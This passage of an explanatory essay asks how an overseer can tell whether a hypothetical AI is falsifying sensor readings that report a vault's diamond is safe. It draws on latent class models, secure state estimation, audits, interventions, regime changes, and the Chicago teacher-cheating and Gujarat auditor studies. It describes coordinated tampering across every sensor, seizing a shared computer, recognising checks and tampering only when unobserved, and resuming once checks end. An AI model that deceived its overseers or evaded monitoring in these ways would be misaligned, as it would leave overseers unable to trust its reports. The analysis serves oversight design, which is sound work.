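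J = M P Nᵀ and L = M D P Nᵀ.

Here M and N are the matrices of the first and second sensors, P is a diagonal matrix containing p and 1 − p, and D is a diagonal matrix containing the third sensor's probability of showing "safe" in each state. Multiplying L by the inverse of J removes P and N:

L J⁻¹ = M D M⁻¹.

The left-hand side contains only data, and the right-hand side is its eigenvalue decomposition. In this example L J⁻¹ has the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 0.75). Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.75, and its eigenvectors, scaled so that their entries sum to one, are (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.25). So in one state the first and third sensors always show "safe", and in the other each shows "safe" 75% of the time. The first sensor shows "safe" in 90% of all episodes, so 0.9 = p + 0.75(1 − p), and the owner can calculate the true safety rate, p = 0.6, without opening the vault.

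The calculation does not show which state is which. The data would be the same if the diamond were safe in only 40% of episodes and the sensors always showed "safe" when it was gone. Hui and Walter found the same kind of mirror image in their medical problem and ruled it out by assuming that the standard test does better than chance. For a vault sensor, this assumption means a is greater than b.

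With more than two states, the owner needs a stronger rule for matching eigenvectors to states. Hu (2022), in *Identification of Unobservables in Observations*, assumes that the true value is always the most likely reading. This is reasonable for many surveys. Hu reports a comparison of Americans' stated education with their transcripts, in which 77% to 98% answered correctly, depending on their true level. But it is a poor assumption for a tampered sensor. In Vault B, the most likely reading after a loss is "safe". The weaker assumption that a is greater than b still holds there, because 1 is greater than 0.75.

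Hu and Schennach proved in 2008 that this method extends to continuous quantities, such as a power plant's output. The extension also requires conditional independence. Schennach reviews the result in *Measurement systems* (2021) and compares conditional independence to the exclusion restrictions used with instrumental variables.

### Tampering with every sensor at once

An AI that tampers with three sensors has no reason to treat them independently. For example, if it puts a good fake on the pedestal, every camera in the room gives a false reading. The next table shows a thousand typical episodes with three sensors in Vault A, where all three are intact, and in two versions of Vault B.

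| Readings | Vault A | Vault B, all three sensors masked together | Vault B, each sensor masked independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three "safe" | 900 | 900 | 769 |
| Two "safe", one "lost" | 0 | 0 | 169 |
| One "safe", two "lost" | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| Three "lost" | 100 | 100 | 6 |

With independent masking, all three sensors show "safe" in only 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75³ = 77% of episodes, and they often disagree. Each sensor alone still shows "safe" 90% of the time, so the owner can detect the tampering only by comparing them.

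If the AI masks all three sensors together, the readings have the same distribution as in Vault A. Adding a hundred cameras would not change this if the same fake worked on all of them.

An owner who assumed conditional independence would also reach a confident but wrong conclusion about Vault B. In both Vault A and the coordinated version of Vault B, J has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and L J⁻¹ is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0. The owner would therefore calculate that the sensors never make mistakes and that p is 0.9. The model fits the data perfectly in both cases, but this result is right for Vault A and badly wrong for Vault B.

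Spencer, building on a 1988 result by Uebersax, explains why such errors tend to make the sensors look more accurate than they are. Statisticians call this kind of model a *latent class model*, because it sorts cases into unobserved classes within which the sensors' errors are independent. The class, U, need not match the true state, V. In the coordinated version of Vault B, U is whether there appears to be a diamond on the pedestal, and V is whether the real diamond is there.

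Suppose the readings depend on V only through U, and let w be the share of losses in which the diamond appears to be safe. Then the true probability of a "safe" reading after a loss is

w × a + (1 − w) × b,

where a and b are now the probabilities of a "safe" reading in the two classes. As long as a is at least as large as b, this average can't be smaller than b, which is the error rate the model gives. The same reasoning applies to false alarms, so the model can understate both kinds of error but not overstate them. In the vault, a is 1, b is 0 and w is 0.75. The model's error rate is therefore zero, and the true one is 75%.

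Spencer gives an example from a survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates. The survey asked about bad grades in three ways, and researchers checked the answers against the registrar's records. The latent class model estimated that 2.1% of the people who had received a D or an F failed to admit it on the first question, but the figure based on the records was 26.2%. Presumably many people who hid a bad grade on one question also hid it on another, and the model treated their consistent answers as true.

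Spencer discusses a similar result from three hearing tests. The first test's false-positive rate was 13% when estimated with a latent class model, but 40% when the test was compared with a more reliable one. The data come from *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Pepe and Janes, 2007). Pepe and Janes derived formulas that show how such a model turns the associations among three tests into error rates, and they conclude that the estimates have no basis when conditional independence fails.

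The trial data have the same problem, because judges and juries hear the same evidence, and misleading evidence can lead both to the same wrong verdict. Spencer points out that a "correct" verdict could mean the one the evidence supports or the one that matches what the defendant did. Agreement between judge and jury is much better evidence that a verdict is correct in the first sense.

### Different assumptions that fit equally well

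Researchers can try to solve this by including dependence in the model. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes the two most common approaches. One adds terms for tests whose errors are correlated, and the other adds a random quantity for each patient, such as the severity of the disease, that affects several tests at once. Lewis and Torgerson note, however, that each added term uses up one of the free probabilities, so researchers need more tests or more populations.

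Analysts also need to choose the right form of dependence, and the data may not show which one is right. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, show that the wrong choice can bias estimates of both the error rates and the disease's prevalence. With few tests, comparing the models' fit may not reveal which one is wrong. The US National Institutes of Health, in *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, describe the competing models as generally almost impossible to tell apart.

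Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, review work in which even ten tests were typically too few to distinguish two common forms of dependence. They also simulated tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. In one scenario, 250 people, 8% of them infected, took five tests, and a random quantity for each person affected all five results. The average error in a test's estimated detection rate ranged from 40 percentage points too low to 20 too high. Even when the model had the correct form of dependence, the estimated prevalence was 12.3% in one simulated dataset and 37.5% in another.

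The competing models also gave similar answers in this scenario, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right. When Koukounari and colleagues applied the models to real data from Ghana and Uganda, the estimates were again similar, but there was no definitive test to check them against.

Knowing the true state of some patients helped most in the simulations. Verifying 20% of cases greatly reduced the errors, although the detection rates could still be off by 10 points in small samples. Similarly, a vault's owner can open the door on some nights to check the sensors. If this is impossible, the owner must rely on knowing how the sensors work. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* likewise recommends that researchers ideally decide which medical tests are related before they look at the results.

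### Why passing a consistency test is weak evidence

The solar plant's owner could have used the Sargan–Hansen test to compare sunshine and wind as instruments. The same test can also compare sensors. Suppose the plant has three meters, and each shows the true output y plus its own error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to y, the covariance between any two meters equals the variance of y, so the three pairs of meters give three estimates of that variance. Economists call such a quantity *overidentified*.

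The test statistic measures how far the data are from satisfying all the conditions at once, relative to the sampling error. To see what the test can detect, suppose y has a variance of 4 and the AI adds the same falsification t to some of the meters, where t has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to y.

| Falsified meters | Covariance of 1 and 2 | Covariance of 1 and 3 | Covariance of 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
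| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the AI falsifies two meters, the estimates conflict, and with enough data the test will reject the model. If it falsifies all three, the estimates agree on 5, the variance of y + t. This value is wrong, but it satisfies every condition, so the test statistic is as small as it would be if no meter had been falsified.

The test would also miss this falsification if it affected only one meter. All three covariances would stay at 4, and the extra variance would look like ordinary noise in that meter.

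### Limiting how many sensors the AI can reach

Conditional independence restricts how the sensors' errors are related. An owner could instead assume a limit on how many sensors the AI can corrupt, and allow the corrupted ones to report any reading.

If every intact sensor shows the true state exactly and the AI can corrupt at most q sensors, then 2q + 1 sensors are enough to determine the true state. For example, with five sensors and q = 2, at least three sensors are intact and show the true state, so a false state can appear on at most two. Any state that three or more sensors show must therefore be true, even if the AI perfectly coordinates the two it corrupts.

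Four sensors would not be enough. Suppose sensors 1 and 2 show "safe" and sensors 3 and 4 show "lost". The AI could have produced these same readings by corrupting 3 and 4 when the diamond is safe, or by corrupting 1 and 2 when the diamond is gone.

Fewer sensors are needed if they all agree. Among any q + 1 sensors at least one is intact, so if they all show the same state, that state is the true one. Three sensors that all show the diamond is safe prove that it is if the AI can corrupt only two of them, but they prove nothing if it can corrupt all three. This holds for a single night, so the owner does not need a long record or any knowledge of error rates. However, sensors that fail by accident also count towards q.

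Many real sensors measure only part of the state. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, deal with such sensors and with systems that change over time. They write the system as

x(t + 1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t),

where x is the state, a list of n numbers, and y contains the sensors' readings. The matrix A describes how the state changes, C describes what each sensor measures, and e(t) is whatever the attacker adds to the readings. The entries of e(t) can be of any size, but they are zero except for a fixed set of at most q sensors, which the defender doesn't know.

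Fawzi and colleagues prove that the defender can always recover the initial state from T rounds of readings if and only if, for every z other than zero,

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q.

In the last term, A is raised to the power T − 1. The vector z is the difference between two possible initial states, and each supp term is the set of sensors whose readings would differ between those states in a given round. The left-hand side therefore counts the sensors whose readings would differ in at least one round. The defender needs this number to exceed 2q for every pair of different initial states.

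The proof follows the example with four sensors. If two states give different readings on at most 2q sensors, we can split those sensors into two groups of at most q. An attacker who controls one group in the first state can produce the same readings as an attacker who controls the other group in the second. Conversely, if two states can each explain the same readings with at most q corrupted sensors, they can differ only on those corrupted sensors, of which there are at most 2q in total. When each sensor shows the whole state and there is only one round, the left-hand side of the condition is the number of sensors, so there must be at least 2q + 1.

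Several rounds of readings can help when one round leaves out part of the state. Suppose that the solar plant's battery gains the same unknown amount of charge every hour, and that five gauges show the charge. Two states with equal charge but different charging rates give the same reading on every gauge at first, so the count of gauges that differ is zero. An hour later the count is five. Since 5 is greater than 2 × 2, the owner can work out both the charge and the rate after two rounds, even if two of the gauges are corrupt. Further rounds do not raise this limit, because Fawzi and colleagues show that rounds beyond the nth never increase the number of corrupt sensors that the defender can tolerate, which is always less than half of the total.

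The condition guarantees that the readings determine the state, but finding that state may take a lot of computation. The defender can search for the state that explains the readings with the fewest corrupt sensors. This problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Fawzi and colleagues also propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies rather than the number of sensors that have them. For this method to work, the difference between the readings that any two states produce must be spread widely enough that the total on any q sensors is smaller than the total on the rest.

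The result also assumes that the set of corrupt sensors stays the same. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic when taking control of a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. An AI that already has access to the sensors' software could switch between them much faster. If it falsifies two gauges in the first hour and two others in the second, the owner has to count all four as corrupt, which is too many for a system with five.

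The value of q has to come from outside the readings, because five corrupt sensors can agree as well as five intact ones. The owner can estimate it by listing the actions available to the AI and counting how many sensors each would affect. A fake diamond affects all the cameras, so five cameras protect against it no better than one. Lewis and Torgerson make a similar point about medical tests. They would treat the tests' errors as independent only if the tests rest on different biology, such as examining tissue for visible damage and testing for a pathogen's DNA.

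For a vault, this suggests adding a scale or an X-ray scanner, which may detect a fake that looks right. But using instruments that work on different physical principles is not enough if they all send their readings through the same computer. An AI that gains control of that computer can falsify every reading, so with five instruments the owner would have to set q at five.

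## Audits, interventions and changes of regime

When an AI can reach every instrument, the owner can still collect other kinds of data by opening the vault, removing the diamond and watching the sensor, or changing the rules the AI works under and comparing the readings before and after. Any of these can distinguish Vault A from Vault B if the AI does not adapt to it.

### Opening the vault on random nights

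An audit records the true state in some episodes. Suppose the owner of Vault B picks ten "safe" readings at random and opens the vault after each one. A third of Vault B's "safe" readings are false, so the chance of finding the diamond all ten times is (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%. In Vault A, the owner would find it every time.

Ten clean inspections therefore favour Vault A over Vault B by a likelihood ratio of (3/2)^10, or about 58. Readings alone would leave the ratio at 1, however many there were. An owner who first thought Vault A nineteen times as likely as Vault B would now think it about 1,100 times as likely. Finding the vault empty even once after a "safe" reading would rule out Vault A.

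Milder tampering takes more inspections to rule out. If the sensor gives no false alarms and a share f of its "safe" readings is false, the true safety rate is p = 0.9 × (1 − f). After ten clean inspections, the owner can be 95% confident only that f is below 26%, and so that p is above 0.67. After a hundred, the owner can be equally confident that f is below 3% and p is above 0.87.

If false alarms are possible, the owner should inspect a random selection of all nights, including those with "lost" readings. Statisticians call this a *validation sample*. In Vault B, a hundred typical inspections would find the diamond safe on 60 nights and missing on 40. The reading would be "safe" on all of the 60 and on 30 of the 40, so the sensor's probabilities of showing "safe" in the two states are a = 1 and b = 0.75. The owner can then use these rates to interpret readings from nights without an inspection:

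p = (r − b)/(a − b) = (0.9 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.6.

The division magnifies errors. In this example, an error of 1 percentage point in r becomes an error of 4 points in p.

The formula also assumes that a and b stay the same after the inspections end. If r rises to 0.95 the next year, the formula gives p = 0.8. But the AI could have caused the same rise by masking 87.5% of losses instead of 75%, with the diamond still safe on only 60% of nights. The owner has to keep inspecting to tell these explanations apart.

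### Emptying the vault on purpose

In an intervention, the owner sets the true state and watches the reading. Suppose the owner secretly empties the vault on ten nights. Intact sensors show "lost" every time. The sensors in Vault B show "lost" with probability 0.25 each time, so they show it on all ten nights with probability 0.25^10, or about one in a million. This assumes that the AI cannot tell an intervention from a real loss.

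Removals are especially useful when losses are rare. If the diamond is safe on 99% of nights and the AI masks every loss, only one "safe" reading in a hundred is false. The owner would need about 300 random inspections for a 95% chance of finding a false one, but a single removal would reveal the mask.

An intervention also works when the owner can't recognise the true state by looking. Someone who can't tell a diamond from a good fake still knows that a vault is empty after emptying it. Similarly, a programmer who can't find the existing faults in a piece of software can plant a known one and see whether the automatic tests report it.

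Removals can still mislead us about ordinary nights. In one version of Vault B, the AI's mask responds to the diamond's absence, whatever the cause, and works 75% of the time. In another version, the AI lets a thief in on 30% of nights and replays old footage on those nights. On another 10% of nights, a thief gets in without the AI's help and the sensor works normally.

| Per thousand nights | Mask responds to any loss | AI arranges both the theft and the mask |
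|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, reading "safe" | 600 | 600 |
| Diamond lost, reading "safe" | 300 | 300 |
| Diamond lost, reading "lost" | 100 | 100 |
| "Safe" readings if the owner removes the diamond every night | 750 | 300 |

Inspections cannot distinguish these versions, even if the owner inspects every night, because the true state and the reading have the same joint distribution in both. Removals can distinguish them, because in the second version a removal goes unreported only if the AI is replaying footage that night.

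An owner of the second version who relied on removals alone would estimate b at 0.3 and calculate p as (0.9 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.86. Inspecting ordinary nights at random would have shown that the true value of p is 0.6.

### Why observation does not settle the effects of interventions

The two versions are an instance of a general result. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) work with *structural causal models* in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. These models resemble structures in Koopmans and Reiersol's sense, but they also have a rule for interventions. The effect of setting a variable is found by replacing the equation that normally determines it with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged.

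The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished three levels of questions that every model of this kind can be used to answer: what one would observe by only watching, what would happen after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Audits belong to the first level even though they reveal the truth, because the owner only records what happened.

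By the *causal hierarchy theorem*, the levels remain distinct for almost every model, so data from one level leave some question at a higher level open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The first two levels are distinct for every model, since there is always another model with the same observational distribution but different effects of interventions.

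Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with a treatment and a recovery, each of which happens half the time. Let U₁ and U₂ be two fair coin tosses with values 0 and 1. In the first model, treatment depends only on U₁ and recovery only on U₂, so the treatment has no effect. In the second, patients get the treatment when the tosses agree. They recover in two cases: if U₁ is 1, or if U₁ is 0, U₂ is 1 and they are treated. Without intervention, the second case never occurs, because patients go untreated when the tosses disagree. All four combinations of treatment and recovery are therefore equally common in both models. But if a doctor treats everyone, half of the patients recover in the first model and three quarters in the second.

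An experiment would distinguish these two models, but it would not answer every question about individual patients. In a third model, the treatment saves half of the patients and kills the other half, so its average effect is zero and a trial would give the same results as if it did nothing. Yet a treated patient who died would have lived without it.

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference remains possible despite the theorem. The theorem means that inferring the effects of interventions from observations requires added assumptions. One such assumption, the exclusion of rainfall from the demand equation, allowed an analyst with passive market data to work out how buyers would respond to a tax.

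Leonid Hurwicz had connected structure with interventions in 1962, arguing that an equation is structural only relative to a class of modifications, meaning changes to the system that leave the equation intact. Koopmans's forged demand equation holds while the market works as before and fails when the government introduces a tax. Likewise, the figure of 75% for masked losses holds for any loss in one version of Vault B, but in the other it describes only the usual mix of thefts, so it changes when that mix does. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) draws on Hurwicz for the principle that the weaker a model's identifying assumptions are, the fewer modifications it can predict the effects of.

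### Two theories that separate only when the rules change

Economists can rarely experiment on a whole economy, but governments sometimes change how they run it. *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (Sargent, 1976) addressed a dispute about the effects of such changes. Keynesian economists thought a central bank could soften recessions by systematically expanding the money supply. Their opponents held that only unexpected changes in money affect output, so a policy people can foresee has no effect on it.

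A small numerical version shows the difficulty. Let y be output and m the money supply, both measured as deviations from normal. The central bank follows the rule m = −0.2y₋₁ + e, where y₋₁ is last period's output and e is an unpredictable part. The two theories are:

money matters: y = m + 0.7y₋₁ + u

only surprises matter: y = (m − expected m) + 0.5y₋₁ + u.

People who know the rule expect m to be −0.2y₋₁, so the surprise is m + 0.2y₋₁. Substituting this into the second equation gives the first, with the same disturbance u, so both theories fit equally well no matter how long the record is.

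Now suppose the bank responds more strongly to recessions and adopts the rule m = −0.7y₋₁ + e.

| Average share of a slump that remains one period later | Money matters | Only surprises matter |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 50% | 50% |
| New rule | 0% | 50% |

If money matters, the new rule ends slumps within one period on average, but if only surprises matter, it has no effect, because people expect the extra money. An economist can also check which equation still holds after the change. If the surprise theory is right, the coefficient of 0.7 in the rival equation becomes 1.2. If the rival theory is right, the coefficient of 0.5 in the surprise equation becomes zero.

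Sargent's later survey, *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality*, describes an attempt to do this with American data, which Neftci and Sargent (1978) published separately as *A little bit of evidence on the natural rate hypothesis*. They found that monetary policy had changed in 1965 and, in a separate dataset for 1919 to 1940, after 1929. Both times they could reject the hypothesis that the money equation had stayed the same, at significance levels of 0.002 and 0.008. For the surprise equation the levels were 0.062 and 0.076, just short of the usual threshold for rejection. Sargent called this evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular" and noted that both equations may have been unstable.

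McCallum (1979), in *On the Observational Inequivalence of Classical and Keynesian Models*, disputed the equivalence, and Sargent replied in the same issue of the journal. Data from a single regime could distinguish the two theories, but only with an exclusion restriction. Suppose the central bank's rule also responds to last period's money supply, and everyone agrees that last period's money supply has no direct effect on output. The surprise theory then implies that it should help to predict output once m and y₋₁ are known, because it affects what people expect, and the other theory implies that it should not. Sargent points out that such tests can reject a narrow version of the surprise theory without rejecting a broader one, in which past surprises also matter, that has the same policy implications.

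Even a large change of regime may not show which of several explanations is correct. King and Watson (1994), in *The post-war U.S. Phillips curve*, studied the trade-off between inflation and unemployment before and after 1970, when American inflation rose. With traditional Keynesian assumptions, a lasting rise of one percentage point in inflation lowered unemployment by 1.3 points in the earlier period and 0.57 in the later one. With monetarist assumptions, the figures were 0.47 and 0.23, and a third set of assumptions gave almost no trade-off in either period. All three models fitted the data equally well. King and Watson also show that economists can estimate the long-run trade-off without a change of regime if inflation shifts permanently within the existing one.

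### Using a break as an instrument

A change in one part of a system can identify the parts that stay the same. *Identifying the Monetary Transmission Mechanism using Structural Breaks* (Beyer and Farmer, 2003) develops this idea. In Koopmans's market, for example, demand was q = 12 − p and supply was q = p, apart from shifts that average to zero. Suppose new growers enter on a known date and supply becomes q = p + 2. The average price then falls from 6 to 5 and the average quantity rises from 6 to 7. If demand has not changed, both points lie on the demand curve, so its slope is −1. The forged demand equation would have put the new quantity at 6.33.

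The break identifies demand, as rainfall did, but not supply, the equation that changed. In a system with more equations, some of the stable ones may also remain unidentified. Beyer and Farmer show that a change in a central bank's policy cannot separate the effect of unemployment on inflation from the effect of inflation on unemployment. The change can still identify how both respond to the interest rate, which is all the bank needs to know to choose its best policy.

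They applied the method to American data from 1970 to 1999, with a break in late 1979, when Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve. They attributed the instability entirely to a change in the Federal Reserve's policy rule. Sims and Zha (2004), in *Were There Regime Switches in U.S. Monetary Policy?*, found that a model in which only the size of the random disturbances changed fitted best. Among the models that allowed other changes as well, the best was one in which only the policy rule also changed. The method thus depends on knowing what changed, which the data may not make clear.

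The owner of a vault has an advantage here because they can cause the break, for example by cutting the AI's access to the sensor on a known date. After the cut, the sensor in Vault A still shows "safe" on 90% of nights, while the figure in Vault B falls to 60%, the true safety rate. If the true rate was the same before the change, the AI in Vault B must have been masking (0.9 − 0.6)/0.4, or 75%, of the losses.

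This calculation assumes the owner has stopped the masking completely. If the new restriction only reduces it by an unknown amount, and the share of "safe" readings falls to 75%, the owner learns that p is at most 0.75 but still has no lower limit above zero.

### When the AI adapts to the checks

The calculation also assumes that the AI protects the diamond as well after losing access to the sensor as it did before. An AI that can no longer falsify readings might work harder at real protection. If it raised the true safety rate in Vault B to 90%, the sensor would show "safe" as often as before, and the owner would wrongly conclude that the AI had not tampered. The opposite error could occur in Vault A if the AI needs the sensor to stop thieves. Cutting its access could then lower the true safety rate to 60% and make an honest AI look like a tamperer.

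The economist Robert Lucas raised this kind of objection to economic forecasting in 1976. The *Lucas critique* is that people's behaviour depends on what they expect the authorities to do, so a relationship estimated under one policy may change under another.

Sargent gives an example from a test that Robert Solow and James Tobin proposed in 1967 of whether expected inflation affects unemployment. They assumed that people eventually expect whatever inflation rate they have been seeing. This is sensible if inflation jumps once and stays at its new level. But if only 30% of one period's inflation typically carries over into the next, sensible people will expect only 30% of it to continue. The estimated effect of expected inflation would then be 70% of the effect of unexpected inflation, even if the true effect of expected inflation is zero.

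The main danger for the owner of Vault B is that the AI recognises checks and leaves the sensor alone during them. Suppose it recognises a given share of removals and still masks 75% of the others.

| Share of removals the AI recognises | Chance that a removal shows "lost" | Chance that ten removals all show "lost" | Removals needed for a 95% chance of catching the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | one in a million | 3 |
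| 50% | 62.5% | 0.9% | 7 |
| 90% | 92.5% | 46% | 39 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | impossible |

If the AI recognises checks perfectly, removals give the same results in both vaults, and the two are observationally equivalent again. Some language models can already recognise at least some evaluations, so an overseer can't assume that recognition rates are low. Repeating the same check may also raise these rates, if the AI learns what the checks have in common.

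Removals should therefore resemble ordinary thefts in everything the AI can observe, including the time of night, the route through the building and what the owner does beforehand. An AI that cannot tell the two apart can mask thefts only by masking some removals as well, and each masked removal gives the owner proof of tampering.

Leeper and Zha studied a related problem for central banks. In their model, the public cannot see which policy regime is in force and infers it from the bank's actions. Leeper and Zha call an action modest if its effects stay within the range people are used to, roughly two standard deviations, because people then have little reason to change their beliefs or behaviour. A small change that persists is more likely to alter beliefs than a large but brief one. By the same reasoning, a few randomly timed removals are less likely to alert an AI than weekly ones. However,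 the public in the model is not trying to evade anything, and an AI that looks for signs of a check may need much less evidence.

Audits are easier to hide from the AI than removals, because the owner can choose which nights to inspect after the readings are in. When the AI decides whether to falsify a reading, it has no sign of whether that night will be inspected. It could still replace the diamond before the owner arrives, so the delay between the reading and the inspection should be short. A removal has to happen before the reading, so the AI may notice it.

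If the AI learns the inspection dates in advance, random selection still provides some protection. Suppose it switches off the mask on those nights but doesn't protect the diamond any better. The inspections will find no false readings, but the sensor will show "safe" on only 60% of inspected nights, compared with 90% of the others. Over fifty inspections, that is about 30 "safe" readings instead of the 45 the owner would expect. To remove this difference, the AI would have to keep the diamond safe on 90% of the inspected nights. It may be able to do that for a few nights even if it doesn't the rest of the time.

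Checks can also change the AI's behaviour even when it can't tell which losses are checks. If it knows that some of them are, it might stop tampering to avoid being caught. The owner would then get a correct estimate of the safety rate for as long as the checks continue. Ending the checks after a year in which they found no tampering would be another change of regime, and the AI might start tampering again.

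## How economists have caught falsified measurements

Economists have used audits, changes of regime and second gauges to study people who had good reasons to falsify data. Four of the best-known studies cover schoolteachers, pollution auditors, city officials and national governments. All four found falsification, but some located it more precisely than others.

Random inspections can show how often a sensor's readings are false, but not whether a particular uninspected reading is false. The owner of Vault B knows from random inspections that about a third of its "safe" readings are false. If the sensor shows "safe" tonight and nobody opens the door, the owner still can't say whether that reading is false. The rate may be enough to decide whether to keep using a sensor, but firing a teacher requires evidence about that teacher.

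### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

In the late 1990s, Chicago's public schools attached serious consequences to a multiple-choice exam, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and pupils in some grades needed a minimum score to move up. After the exam, school staff erased stray marks on the answer sheets and darkened faint ones, which gave them a chance to change answers.

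In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for this kind of cheating in more than 700,000 yearly pupil records from 1993 to 2000. They had each pupil's answer to each question but not the answer sheets themselves, so they couldn't check for erasures and looked for two other signs instead.

One sign is a gain that vanishes. Changing pupils' answers teaches them nothing, so their scores should drop back the next year. Jacob and Levitt ranked classes from 0 to 1 by their average gain and calculated

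(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of the same pupils' gain next year)².

A class that ranks at 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71, while a class that ranks in the middle both years scores 0.5.

The other sign is an odd pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt used pupils' backgrounds and their scores in other years to predict how likely each pupil was to choose each answer. They then ranked classes by the least probable block of identical answers, by how similar the pupils' answers were overall, and by how much that similarity varied between questions. They used a fourth measure to find classes that missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

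Suspicious answers and large swings in scores both sometimes occur by chance. Across most of the data the two signs were only slightly correlated, but among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with large swings rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating. To do so, they had to assume that cheating makes the two signs more likely to occur together, that cheating classes would otherwise have looked like honest ones, and that in honest classes the correlation between the signs is the same at the extremes as in the middle. The last assumption has a similar role to conditional independence in the models of medical tests, but it allows some correlation.

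In a made-up example of the method, 50 of 1,000 classes have very suspicious answers. Based on the rest of the data, we would expect 3 of those 50 to also have large swings in scores, but 14 do. The excess is 11 classes, so the estimated rate of cheating is 1.1%. The calculation doesn't show which 11 of the 14 cheated.

In the real data, Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in 1.1% to 2.1% of classes on a single test, depending on where they set the cut-offs. For cheating on at least one of the four tests in a year, the estimates ranged from 3.4% to 5.6%. They summarise this as a minimum of 4–5%.

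They had to rule out several innocent explanations:

- The method might find cheating in any data. When they assigned pupils to imaginary classes at random, however, it found none.
- A teacher might have spent months on one topic, such as fractions. But the questions with the most similar answers were no more likely to test the same skill in suspected classes than in others.
- The pupils themselves might have cheated. But pupils with suspicious answers in one year were no more likely to have them in other years.
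- The teacher might simply be very good. Jacob and Levitt simulated a teacher who raised scores by six questions for half the class, with some of the gain lasting into the next year. The method flagged this teacher only 2% of the time.

The method often missed simulated cheating as well. When Jacob and Levitt changed three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, they detected the cheating 4% of the time. When they changed six answers for half of a class, they detected it less than 60% of the time, or 34% if the changes were scattered through the test.

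### The retests

In spring 2002, the head of Chicago's schools, Arne Duncan, invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to choose classes for a second exam under strict supervision. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results for 117 classes, which took a different version of the test a few weeks after the first. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on the scale used here.

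| Classes | Gain in reading from 2001 to the first 2002 test | Change between the first test and the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and a large gain | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without a large gain | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Anonymous accusation | 26.2 | −6.8 |
| Large gain without suspicious answers | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 |

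The randomly chosen classes lost little on the retest, so reduced effort is unlikely to explain the larger falls elsewhere, even though staff had told pupils that the retest would not count. Classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept their gains in reading, which is evidence against the other explanation, that scores fell because unusually good results tend to be partly luck. The contrast between these classes and the most suspicious ones was weaker in mathematics, where they lost 3.3 and 10.7 points respectively.

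Among classes with large gains and ordinary answers, the biggest loss in reading on the retest was 7 points. More than 80% of the most suspicious classes lost more than that. School officials investigated the 29 classes with the largest losses, examining erasures and visiting the schools. According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, six teachers lost their jobs and three principals received reprimands.

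Jacob and Levitt also used the results to check which signs were most useful. Getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong best predicted a loss on the retest. Blocks of identical answers predicted it fairly poorly, even though they look very suspicious.

*Rotten Apples* treats cheating mainly as something individual teachers do. *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?*, a later analysis of cheating scandals, argues that this cannot explain the largest outbreaks, which school and district leaders organised. The distinction matters for detection as well as blame, because if a school inflates scores every year, its pupils' gains persist and the first of the two signs is missing. A supervised retest would still expose the cheating. Jacob and Levitt found evidence of centrally organised cheating in at least two schools, but they could not measure how common it was because officials avoided retesting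 many classes in the same school.

### Auditors who work for the plants they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and they normally choose and pay the auditor themselves. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. This suggests that auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported.

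Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a reformed system and left the others under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
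- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Towards the end, the engineers also made these *back-checks* at a sample of plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. Each back-check measured the same pollutants at the same places as the audit, usually within a couple of weeks. Treating the difference between the two readings as falsification assumes that the engineers reported honestly and that pollution was, on average, the same on both visits.

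Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, while the back-checks showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit.

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Clustering alone would not have proved that auditors made up their readings. Plants might save money by cleaning their smoke only as much as the law requires, or the government might have set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. But in either case, the back-checks would have clustered below the limit too.

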